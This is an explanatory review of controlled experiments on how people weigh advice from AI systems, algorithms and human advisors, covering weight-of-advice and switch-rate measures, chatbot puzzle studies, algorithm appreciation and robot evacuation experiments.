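# Deference to AI and deference to any confident advisor: what controlled experiments show

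## What it means to over-rely on an advisor

Overreliance on AI means relying on an AI system's advice more than the system's accuracy warrants. A doctor who gives up her own correct diagnosis for a program's wrong one may be overrelying, and so may a programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot without reading it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general, called excessive reliance on a machine "misuse" and neglect of a useful one "disuse". Interest in the problem has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write fluently on nearly any subject whether or not they are right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures and harms. They counted as overreliance any case in which people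 relied on an AI system without adequate checking, and found that such incidents became more numerous between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread.

People also accept wrong advice from each other, as when patients follow mistaken doctors or investors follow mistaken brokers. A report that someone believed a chatbot therefore doesn't show whether they would have believed a human who said the same thing. Experiments can test this by keeping the advice the same and changing the advisor. Psychologists ran experiments on human advice long before chatbots, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) reviews 120 articles on AI advice against that older literature. It defines advice as communication that bears on a decision-maker's future action and at least seems meant to guide it. A colleague's hunch, a chatbot's answer and a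 computed risk score all fit this definition, as long as the person who receives the advice makes the final decision.

### First answer, advice, final answer

In the standard experiment on advice, called a judge-advisor design, a participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, then gives a final answer. The advisor may be a person, a group or an algorithm. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) describe a typical case from 2000 in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls. The students saw another estimate for each date and could then revise their own. They earned 12 shekels (about $3.60) for taking part and one more for each estimate that was more accurate than average.

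The first answer matters because it records what the participant thought before the advice arrived. With it, a researcher can calculate the weight of advice (WOA), the usual measure of reliance for numerical estimates:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, an advisor says 150, and the participant settles on 130. The participant has moved 30 of the 50 coins separating the first guess from the advice, so the weight of advice (WOA) is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. Staying at 100 would have given 0, and adopting 150 would have given 1. Values outside that range are rare and occur when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. If the first guess equals the advice, WOA is undefined because the denominator is zero.

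The formula does not include the true number of coins. If the jar holds 150, the participant's estimate improved but should have moved further. If it holds 100, the first guess was exactly right and following the advice made it worse. WOA is 0.6 in both cases, so a high WOA shows strong reliance but cannot by itself show overreliance.

Many decisions are choices between separate options, such as whether to grant a loan or which of four answers to mark, so a participant cannot move partway toward the advice. For these decisions, researchers use the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the advice in which the participant changed to the advised option. They exclude cases of initial agreement because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether a participant who already held the advised answer relied on the advice or on their own judgement.

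Counting decisions in which the participant already agreed with the advice can be badly misleading. Suppose a participant makes 100 decisions, agrees with the advice at first in 60, and switches to it in 10 of the remaining 40. The final answers match the advice 70 times, but the switch rate is only 25%. Another participant agrees at first in 20 decisions and switches in 50 of the remaining 80, which also gives 70 matches but a switch rate of 62.5%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found both measures in use. They call them the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Some experiments show the advice from the start and record no first answer, so their switch rate can't be calculated. Researchers can still use them to compare two advisors if participants are assigned to the advisors at random, since initial agreement should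 then be about equal in both groups.

WOA and the switch rate both measure behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Trust and behaviour don't always match, since a person may distrust a system and use it anyway to save time.

### How people treat advice from other people

In most experiments people give others' advice too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. According to Løhre and Halkjelsvik, a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal put the typical weight of advice (WOA) at 0.2 to 0.3. A more recent meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, found an average of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. Average WOA was 0.32 when information about the advisor suggested the advice would be poor, 0.37 when it suggested middling advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. People moved about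 a third of the way even toward advice they had reason to think was poor, perhaps because they are reluctant to turn down help.

The conclusion that people use advice "too little" is based on how averaging reduces error. Suppose the jar holds 120 coins. A guess of 100 is off by 20 and advice of 150 is off by 30, but their average, 125, is off by only 5 because one is too low and the other too high, so the errors partly cancel. If the guess is 130 instead, both are too high, and the average is off by 20, while the guess alone is off by 10. Over many questions, when two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average is usually more accurate than either person's guess. The best WOA is then 0.5, which is higher than the typical 0.39.

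The benchmark moves when one party is better than the other. For unbiased estimates with independent errors, the weight on advice that minimises the expected squared error is

w = σ²(judge) ÷ [σ²(judge) + σ²(advisor)]

where σ² is the variance of each party's errors. An advisor whose typical error (σ) is half the judge's deserves a weight of 0.8; one whose typical error is twice the judge's deserves 0.2. The participant with a WOA of 0.6 relies too little on the better advisor and far too much on the worse one. In practice people have to guess at these accuracies. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* notes that such guesses add errors of their own, which is one reason why simple averaging holds up so well when there are many judges, though the problem may be smaller when there are only two. Advice from a group also deserves more weight. If the advice is the mean of four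 independent people who are each as good as the judge, equal weight for all five means a WOA of 0.8.

An average WOA is also a poor guide to any single decision. Responses tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1 because people keep their own estimate, split the difference or adopt the advice outright. If 45 participants in 100 keep their estimate, 32 split the difference and 23 adopt the advice, the average is 0.39, although nobody moved 39% of the way. So people can discount advice on average and still adopt a wrong answer outright in a fair number of cases.

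Discounting is not universal either. Løhre and Halkjelsvik analysed five seasons of a Norwegian television game show whose contestants estimated things like how far a cow walks in a day, with up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) at stake. Contestants could ask for advice from family and friends, from celebrities, or from viewers in their hometown, whose answers were averaged. Across 147 advised estimates, the average WOA was 0.58. The data are observational, and contestants chose when to ask, which probably raised the figure. Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite an experiment by Pálfi and colleagues (2022) in which general practitioners judged the probability of cancer in hypothetical patients and gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54. The doctors seem unusually deferential to a machine when compared with the usual 0.39, but not when compared with the game show contestants. The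 tasks, the stakes and the quality of the advice all differ, and comparing a WOA for AI from one experiment with a WOA for humans from another cannot show which advisor people prefer.

### Three claims about AI advice

Writers on AI advice often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that people follow wrong AI advice, that they rely on AI more than its accuracy warrants, and that they rely on AI more than on a comparable human.

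Following wrong advice is the easiest to observe. A researcher supplies some wrong answers and counts how many participants end up with them. Many studies call the result overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments graded reliance this way, by whether the advice was right. The crudest measure includes participants who started with a wrong answer, received the same answer as advice and kept it, although the advice changed nothing. A stricter measure counts only correct first answers that became wrong after the advice, as a share of all initial disagreements with the advice.

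*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a deeper problem with even the strict count, which is that it grades reliance by outcome. If a person gets 60% of questions right and an AI gets 99.999% right, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and doing so is sensible even on the rare question the AI gets wrong. Or suppose an AI gives the same forecast for two loan applicants with identical files, and one repays while the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes reliance on the AI appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applicants apart beforehand. The paper instead proposes "strategy-graded" reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate when the AI can be expected to outperform the person.

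Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a formula. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which is a formal version of the switch rate. Their benchmark is the reliance level of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the two answers to maximise the expected payoff. Overreliance is a reliance level above that benchmark, and underreliance is a level below it.

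The change of definition affects how we interpret results. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions, they found that participants relied on the AI more than the benchmark, but the excess reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would not have helped those participants much, because they had trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones.

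Which accuracy counts is still debatable, because participants can act only on what they know or can reasonably infer. If a researcher shows participants only selected errors from a system that is nearly always right, following its advice may still be the best choice for people who know its record but not how the cases were selected.

The comparative claim concerns human advisors as well as AI, unlike claims about following wrong advice or overreliance. Researchers call it algorithm appreciation when people give advice more weight because they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm aversion when they give it less.

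A made-up example helps distinguish the claims. Participants answer questions with two options, and each case below covers 100 decisions in which their initial answer differed from the advice. One group believes the advice comes from an AI and the other believes it comes from a human, but both receive the same advice. Participants know how often the advice is right in such disagreements but cannot tell when it is wrong. Their best policy is therefore to switch every time if it is right in more than half of the disagreements, and never to switch if it is right in fewer than half.

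| Case | Advice right | Switches, AI label | Switches, human label | Follow wrong AI advice? | Over-rely on AI? | Rely more on AI than on the human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, no preference | 80 | 70 | 70 | Yes, 14 times | No | No |
| Perfect advice, AI preferred | 100 | 70 | 50 | No | No | Yes |
| Poor advice, no preference | 30 | 60 | 60 | Yes, 42 times | Yes | No |
| Poor advice, AI preferred | 30 | 60 | 40 | Yes, 42 times | Yes | Yes |

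When the advice is good and participants have no preference, they accept 14 of the 20 wrong answers (70%) but still rely on the AI too little, since they would do best to switch all 100 times. When the advice is perfect, the group with the AI label relies on it more than the other group and does better as a result. When the advice is poor and both groups switch 60 times, they over-rely on advice in general, not on AI in particular. AI-specific overtrust, meaning overreliance on an AI beyond that on a human with the same message and the same known accuracy, appears only in the bottom row. A person can also over-rely without accepting a wrong answer, since someone who switches on a single question to an advisor that is right 30% of the time has over-relied even if the answer proves correct.

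Without the column for the human label, the answers about wrong advice and overreliance would not change, and only the last column could not be filled in.

Definitions of "automation bias" differ on whether they require a comparison with human advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it without one, as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This includes both acting on a system's wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. Other researchers count following an algorithm's advice as automation bias only if people would have followed identical advice from a human expert less. If people follow an algorithm's poor advice but would have followed a human expert's just as much, the result could therefore count as automation bias under the first definition and as evidence against it under the second.

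The comparison between AI and human advisors must also be fair. Baines and colleagues found that people use advice more when they see the advisor as an expert, whether it is an AI or a human, so participants may follow an AI with a reputation for skill more than an anonymous student even if they don't favor AI as such. They also found that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisors more than against human ones, so a preference for the AI could shrink or reverse once participants have seen it fail. Giving participants the same information about both advisors' accuracy removes part of the problem. The wording of the advice must match too, since a confident tone may itself influence people. A claim of AI-specific overtrust also requires other controls.

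## Following a chatbot's wrong answers when there is no human advisor to compare

In experiments with no human advisor, described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was secretly wrong about half the time. In all three studies, they report "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

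The seven puzzles came from a reworded version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

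In Study 1, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 121 people to solve puzzles alone and 238 to solve them with an optional chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

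People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chat window solved 71.0% when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they didn't open the chat.

### Agreeing with advice and being moved by it

The 80% figure measures how often participants gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot, not how often the chatbot changed their answer. Participants answered each puzzle only once, so someone who had already settled on that answer before opening the chat counts as having followed it. This must have happened often, because people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that tempts people.

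The label "surrender" has the same weakness. Shaw and Nave applied it whenever a participant opened the chat, got a wrong answer and submitted it. Across the three studies, participants submitted the wrong answer in 73.2% of the cases where they opened the chat and got one. The label would also cover a participant who worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer and then opened the chat to check it.

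Experiments that record a first answer show that final answers can match the advice much more often than people who first disagreed switch to it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants answered, saw advice from a panel of AIs and answered again. In one task with a unanimous panel, 94% of final answers matched the advice, but participants who had disagreed at first switched only 67% of the time. With a divided panel, the figures were 85% and 38%.

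The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the chatbot's effect. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, so the group working alone shows roughly how the others would have done without a chatbot. People with access to a chatbot that gave the wrong answer therefore solved about 14 fewer puzzles per 100 than they would have alone.

That average includes the 47% of puzzles on which participants never opened the chat and so never saw the wrong answer. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, the whole loss came from the other 53%. That is 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 correct answers lost per 100 puzzles on which participants opened the chat. They gave the chatbot's wrong answer on about 80 of those 100 puzzles, so they would have been wrong on roughly 53 of them anyway. The assumption is plausible, since participants in Study 2 who rarely or never opened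 the chat scored about as well as people did without the chatbot. But they had chosen not to use it, so this isn't proof.

The loss of 27 correct answers measures the net harm from the chatbot's wrong advice, so it doesn't capture all of the chatbot's influence either. A participant who would have made a different mistake but copied the chatbot's was influenced without becoming less accurate. Any participant who found the right answer because of the chatbot's explanation would offset one whom it misled.

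Researchers can still estimate a switch rate without first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that uses an unaided group to estimate how often people would have disagreed with the advice, then calculates what share of that disagreement disappears in the advised group. If we treat every unaided error as the tempting answer, the averages from Study 1 give 27 switches out of 46 disagreements, or about 59%, when participants opened the chat and got a wrong answer, and about 85% when they got a right one. Both figures assume that people who opened the chat would have done as well as everyone else without it. By this estimate, the chatbot misled people often, but less often than the 80% figure suggests, and people were better than that figure suggests at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

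### Choosing to open the chat

The 80% figure also comes from a self-selected group. Participants who scored higher on a trust-in-AI questionnaire opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers when they did. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking opened it less often. Participants probably also opened it more often on puzzles they found hard. If the advice had appeared on every screen, more sceptics and more people who already knew the answer would have seen it.

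The comparison between right and wrong chatbot answers avoids this problem because each puzzle was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer, and participants opened the chat about equally often for both. Shaw and Nave treat the resulting gap in accuracy as the sign of surrender. They pooled 9,593 trials from 1,372 participants, including a small online sample that repeated Study 1, and found that the odds of a correct answer were 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. But the gap combines the benefit of right answers with the harm of wrong ones, so people who use good advice well also produce a large gap. In Study 1 the gap was about 40 percentage points, of which 25 were improvement over working alone.

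Experiments on film trivia suggest that wrong advice does harm even when people don't choose to see it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, which their chatbot nearly always got wrong. Participants could request its advice in one experiment and saw it automatically in the next. Among participants with no money at stake, accuracy was 28% without AI and 11% with optional advice in the first experiment, and 27% without AI and 7% with automatic advice in the second. The share of responses in which participants declined to answer fell from 32% to 2% with optional advice and from 35% to 1% with automatic advice. Because the two versions ran as separate experiments, the small differences between optional and automatic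 advice may mean little.

### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

In Studies 2 and 3, every participant could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle, which served as the unaided baseline. Study 2 had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Study 3 had 450 participants, some of whom earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

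| Study and group | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot available | Followed wrong answers after opening chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 51% | 80% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% | 75% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% | 72% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 50% | 80% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64% | 63% | 58% |

The middle column combines puzzles with right and wrong chatbot answers, whether or not participants opened the chat. The Study 1 figure is the average of 71.0% and 31.5%.

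The time limit made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers. Bonuses and feedback cut that rate from 80% to 58%. Shaw and Nave conclude that these incentives reduce surrender but don't eliminate it.

People with bonuses and feedback may have done better when the chatbot was wrong because they were much better at the puzzles on their own. Their accuracy fell from 64.2% unaided to 45.5% when the chatbot's answer was wrong, a loss of 19 points. In the group without incentives, it fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a loss of 12 points. Each group lost a little under 30% of the correct answers it would have given alone. These losses are imprecise because the unaided scores rest on one puzzle per person, and they don't adjust for how often each group opened the chat. Still, they give no sign that incentives made people harder to mislead on puzzles they could have solved.

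### Was it unreasonable to follow the chatbot?

Whether participants over-relied on the chatbot depends on what they could know. The manipulation was hidden, so at the start they could judge the chatbot only from their past experience of chatbots. Anyone who had seen one solve school mathematics problems had reason to expect it to be right more than half the time.

Even knowing that the chatbot was right half the time, the average participant in Study 1 could reasonably have copied it. Someone who solves 46% of the puzzles alone, and can't tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, would do slightly better by copying it. Participants with the chatbot scored about 5 points higher overall than those without it. The Study 1 averages therefore don't establish overreliance by Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark. People who could solve most of the puzzles alone stood to lose more by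 copying the chatbot.

The better argument that participants were unreasonable to follow the chatbot's wrong answers is that the answers were easy to check. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes seconds and shows that the total is wrong. But people have to think to check, and participants without bonuses had little reason to make the effort.

The group with bonuses and feedback more plausibly relied too much on the chatbot. They could solve 64% of the puzzles alone, so copying a chatbot that was right half the time would have lowered their scores. The feedback could also have helped them notice its mistakes, yet they followed 58% of its wrong answers after opening the chat. However, they had the chatbot for only six puzzles, which left little time to learn how often it was right, and they scored about as well with it as without it.

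Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational. They argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool because their chatbot was almost always wrong, but their participants didn't know that.

Shaw and Nave similarly call surrender "not inherently irrational". They write that deferring to an AI may be the best policy when it is statistically better than a person. They are more concerned that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

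### What the missing human advisor leaves open

None of the groups in Shaw and Nave's three studies had a human advisor. The studies show that people follow wrong AI advice and become less accurate as a result. They do not establish whether people relied on the chatbot more than its accuracy warranted, and they provide no evidence on whether people would have relied less on a human. A tutor typing the same explanations into the same chat window might have misled just as many participants. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, but advice from a person might have done the same.

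Marcoccia and colleagues did not include a human advisor in their experiment either. They contrast their participants' deference with people's usual discounting of human advice, but the evidence for that discounting comes from other experiments. To show that people defer more to AI, researchers need to include a human advisor in the same experiment, as others have done when testing consistently wrong chatbots.

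*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), an older and much-cited experiment, also lacked a human guide for comparison. A robot led 26 volunteers to a meeting room, taking an efficient route for half of them and a roundabout one for the others. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway through which the volunteers had come in. All 26 followed it. In small follow-up tests, some people still followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken, or when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

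The robot's influence is easier to see than the chatbot's because the robot's directions went against what people usually do. Wagner, a co-author, notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that people tend to leave a building by the door they entered. He also reports that few volunteers noticed the exit sign and that the volunteers rated the emergency low on realism, so some may have followed the robot because they didn't believe they were in danger.

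The robot study's listed test conditions include no human guide. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure", but a human fire warden is also an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor headlined its report on the study *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, although the researchers never compared trust in robots with trust in humans.

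Later evacuation experiments suggest people also respond strongly to what other people do. In a virtual evacuation described in Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, 75% of participants followed a robot that had made no mistakes and offered to lead them to an exit. Only 45% did when a crowd was running the other way. This comparison tested the effect of a crowd, so it can't show whether people would have followed a human guide giving the same directions more or less often than the robot.

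## The same estimate, said to come from an algorithm or from people

The simplest way to compare reliance on an algorithm with reliance on a human advisor is to give everyone the same advice and change only the source label, which tells participants who or what produced it. If two randomly assigned groups rely on the same number differently, the difference is due to their beliefs about the source or to chance. Many of these experiments predate current chatbots, so they show what people expected of the algorithms they knew or imagined at the time.

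*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) gave the effect its name. In its first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his true weight. One group read that this was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment. The other read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged 415 people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice (WOA) was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithm label. Confidence rose by about 4 points out of 100 with the human label and 9 with the algorithm label.

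Logg and colleagues then tested topics where people might want a human opinion. Participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs, or read a description of a stranger and predicted how much that person would like a possible date.

| Task | Human source, as described | WOA, human label | WOA, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
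| Chart positions of songs | 275 other participants combined | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 48 people from another study | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight from a photograph, repeated | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The algorithm label raised weight on advice (WOA) by 0.12 to 0.16 each time. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

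### Preferring the algorithm and still using it too little

None of these results is evidence of overreliance. If errors are independent and the advice is the average of 48 people's estimates, each person being as accurate as the participant, the best WOA is 48/49, or about 0.98. Real people share some of their mistakes, which lowers that figure. But in the weight task the advice was almost exactly right, so anyone who simply adopted it would have done very well. Participants moved less than halfway toward it, and the algorithm label reduced this underuse of good advice.

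The preference may not be a bias, because participants knew almost nothing about either source and could reasonably expect an algorithm to be better at the task than another participant. A crowd average is a fairer comparison because it is often very accurate, but only if participants know that. They may not, since participants in the weight-estimation task gave the average of many people no more weight (0.30) than those in the repeat gave a single participant (0.35), though the two experiments drew on different groups of people.

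Logg and colleagues ran a further experiment, with 671 people, in which the labels gave participants a reason to prefer the algorithm. They described the human advice as the estimate of one person chosen at random from a pool of 314, and the algorithm's advice as based on all 314. Participants relied more on the algorithm, with a WOA of 0.34 compared with 0.24 for the person, but they also underused its advice more. By the researchers' benchmarks, WOA should have been close to 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person.

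### One's own estimate, and professional forecasters

Algorithm appreciation shrank in two conditions. The first was when people could rely on their own estimate instead. In one experiment, 403 people were about to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing the state, they chose whose answer would determine their bonus for accuracy. A statistical model was chosen by 88% of those who could otherwise pick another participant's answer, and by 66% of those who could otherwise pick their own.

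Confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups, but confidence in the alternative differed, because people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. An experiment that asks people to choose between an AI and themselves therefore measures their self-confidence as well as their view of the AI, and a refusal to follow the AI may be weak evidence of how they would treat a human advisor. The 88% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the instructions described the model as sophisticated and credited it to "experienced transportation analysts", while the other participant had no such credentials.

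In the second condition, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Both groups repeated the weight task and made three forecasts, including the chance that Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public again relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on advice from either source, so the label could make little difference.

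Logg and colleagues conclude that this resistance made the professionals less accurate. Members of the public forecast better than the professionals when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about equally well when it was labeled as coming from people. But that conclusion rests on only three events, one of which happened after the advice put its probability at 12%. The result is better evidence that experienced people discount advice of all kinds than that they distrust algorithms in particular.

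### Harder pictures and wrong advice

If people turn to an algorithm because they think it is more competent, they should prefer it more strongly when they doubt their own ability. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tested this in three experiments with 1,500 people in all. Participants estimated how many people were in photographs, some easy and some hard. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

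In the first experiment, each participant saw only one source. WOA was about 0.11 higher with the algorithm label, and the gap widened by about 0.04 on hard pictures. In the second, each participant saw both sources on different pictures. The overall gap was 0.07 and came from the hard pictures. On easy ones, the difference was small and could have been chance. Participants given the algorithm's advice in the first experiment also became more confident in their own first guesses and answered later questions faster. People may therefore put less effort into a task when they expect an algorithm's help, which WOA alone doesn't measure.

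The two labels describe different things, although the number 5,000 in both makes them look equivalent. Averaging people's estimates removes errors that vary from person to person but leaves any error that most people share. Someone who thinks people generally misjudge crowds can therefore reasonably prefer software trained on pictures, and prefer it more when the crowd is hard to count.

In the first two experiments the advice was always correct, so relying on it more could only help. The third experiment is more informative about overtrust because half the advice was double the true number. Participants gave wrong advice about 0.11 less weight than correct advice when they thought it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 less when they thought it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues describe this as a harsher penalty for the algorithm's errors. But the extra penalty, about 0.035,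 was smaller than the algorithm's estimated advantage of 0.059, so the estimates imply that participants still gave wrong advice slightly more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

That comes close to AI-specific overtrust, but participants had no accuracy figures and may have thought the algorithm was right more often.

### Telling people that both sources are 80% accurate

One remedy is to tell participants that both sources are equally accurate. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, told every participant that the advice was 80% accurate. Each question had two possible answers, and participants placed a slider between them to show which they favoured and how strongly. They then saw advice on the same scale, next to an icon of a person or a computer, and could move the slider. The advice was the average answer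 of about 50 earlier participants, which the researchers sometimes shifted at random to make it more varied and less accurate. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether their answers or the advice were right.

The researchers explain the results with a two-step model. In the first step, activation, a person decides whether to use the advice at all. The researchers counted a person as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width, the size of its knob. In the second step, integration, the person decides how far to move. Average WOA is roughly the share of answers that change multiplied by the average WOA among those answers. If half the answers change and their average WOA is 0.8, the overall average is 0.4. If 60% change and their average WOA is still 0.8, the overall average rises to 0.48. A difference in average WOA can therefore come entirely from the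 first step.

| Task | Source expected to do better | Changed answer, human label | Changed answer, AI label | Accuracy gain, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| City in a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Sarcasm in a Reddit post | Human | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
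| Income from census data | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |

The AI label made people more likely to change their answers in three tasks and less likely in the sarcasm task. These differences matched their survey answers about whether an AI or the average person would do better. In a statistical model covering all four tasks, a one-standard-deviation stronger belief in the source they had received raised the odds of using its advice by about 28%. Once the model included this belief, the label made no clear difference. The researchers repeated the painting and sarcasm tasks with about 200 people in the UK and 200 in Asia. The link between belief and changing an answer was similar in the UK and too uncertain to confirm in Asia.

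Among people who used the advice, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sources in how much weight it was given. That supports the two-step model but doesn't show that the second step is identical for both sources, because no test established that any difference was negligible. The comparison also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If the AI label leads some hesitant people to use advice they would have ignored from a human, the two groups of advice users no longer contain the same kinds of people.

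The results also show that stating a source's accuracy is an imperfect control. If participants believe both sources are equally accurate, any remaining preference cannot come from a belief that one is right more often overall. But they may doubt the stated figure, or think it has little bearing on the question in front of them. In a separate test with the painting task, the researchers changed the stated accuracy to 65% or 95% while keeping the advice the same. The estimated effect of prior belief was close to zero at 65%, positive at 80% and negative at 95%, so the test didn't identify a stated accuracy that reliably overrides expectations.

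Even when people believe an advisor's stated accuracy, how much they should rely on the advisor depends on how often it is right when they disagree. Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 two-option questions and an advisor is right on 80. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 38 questions and the advisor is right on 24 of those, or 63%. If the advisor errs only where the person also errs, they disagree on 10 questions and the advisor is right on all of them. Two advisors who are both 80% accurate can therefore deserve different weight, and people may reasonably expect an AI's mistakes to resemble their own less than another person's do.

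Information about accuracy may also do little to change how people revise their beliefs. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people in the United States to judge whether faces belonged to someone over 21, with recommendations from an AI. About half learned how researchers had trained the AI, how accurate it was overall and how often it gave each recommendation for each age group. The rest learned none of this. In both groups, people revised their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a firm opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The experiment had no human advisor, so it can't show whether accuracy information narrows any gap between how people respond to AI advice and to human advice.

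Vodrahalli and colleagues also gave 37 dermatologists advice from a real AI model on whether to biopsy a skin lesion, labeling it as either human or AI advice. The dermatologists changed their answers 29.8% of the time when the advice was labeled human and 29.7% when it was labeled AI. The sample is small, and the supposed human advisor was a stranger, which makes for a weaker comparison than a colleague the doctor knows and trusts.

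### A chatbot against an expert

In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. All the advice came from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, but some students read that it came from an "AI chatbot" and others read that it came from an "expert". Some students in each group also saw a written justification.

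The students gave a probability for each answer before and after the advice, so Zhang adapted the WOA formula. A student who raised the probability of the advised answer from 20% to 60% had moved 40 of the 80 points to certainty, which gives a WOA of 0.5. The average was 0.37. Zhang had predicted that students would give more weight to advice labeled as the chatbot's, but found no significant difference between the labels.

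Students who saw no justification gave the expert an estimated 0.03 less weight than the chatbot, with a standard error of 0.059 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.14 less to 0.09 more. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a preference for the chatbot of about 0.14, which is close to the differences that Logg and colleagues reported. Zhang calculated that detecting an effect as small as the measured one would take a sample about four times larger.

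"Expert" is also vague, since it doesn't specify a field or a record. But an expert should know more than a student, so the easy explanation for a random participant doesn't apply. Giving similar weight to a chatbot and an expert could mean that the students thought highly of chatbots, or that they had little confidence in the unnamed expert. The students also saw the correct answer after every question, so they had less reason to rely on the label as they learned how good the advice was. Those who had seen more accurate advice gave later advice more weight.

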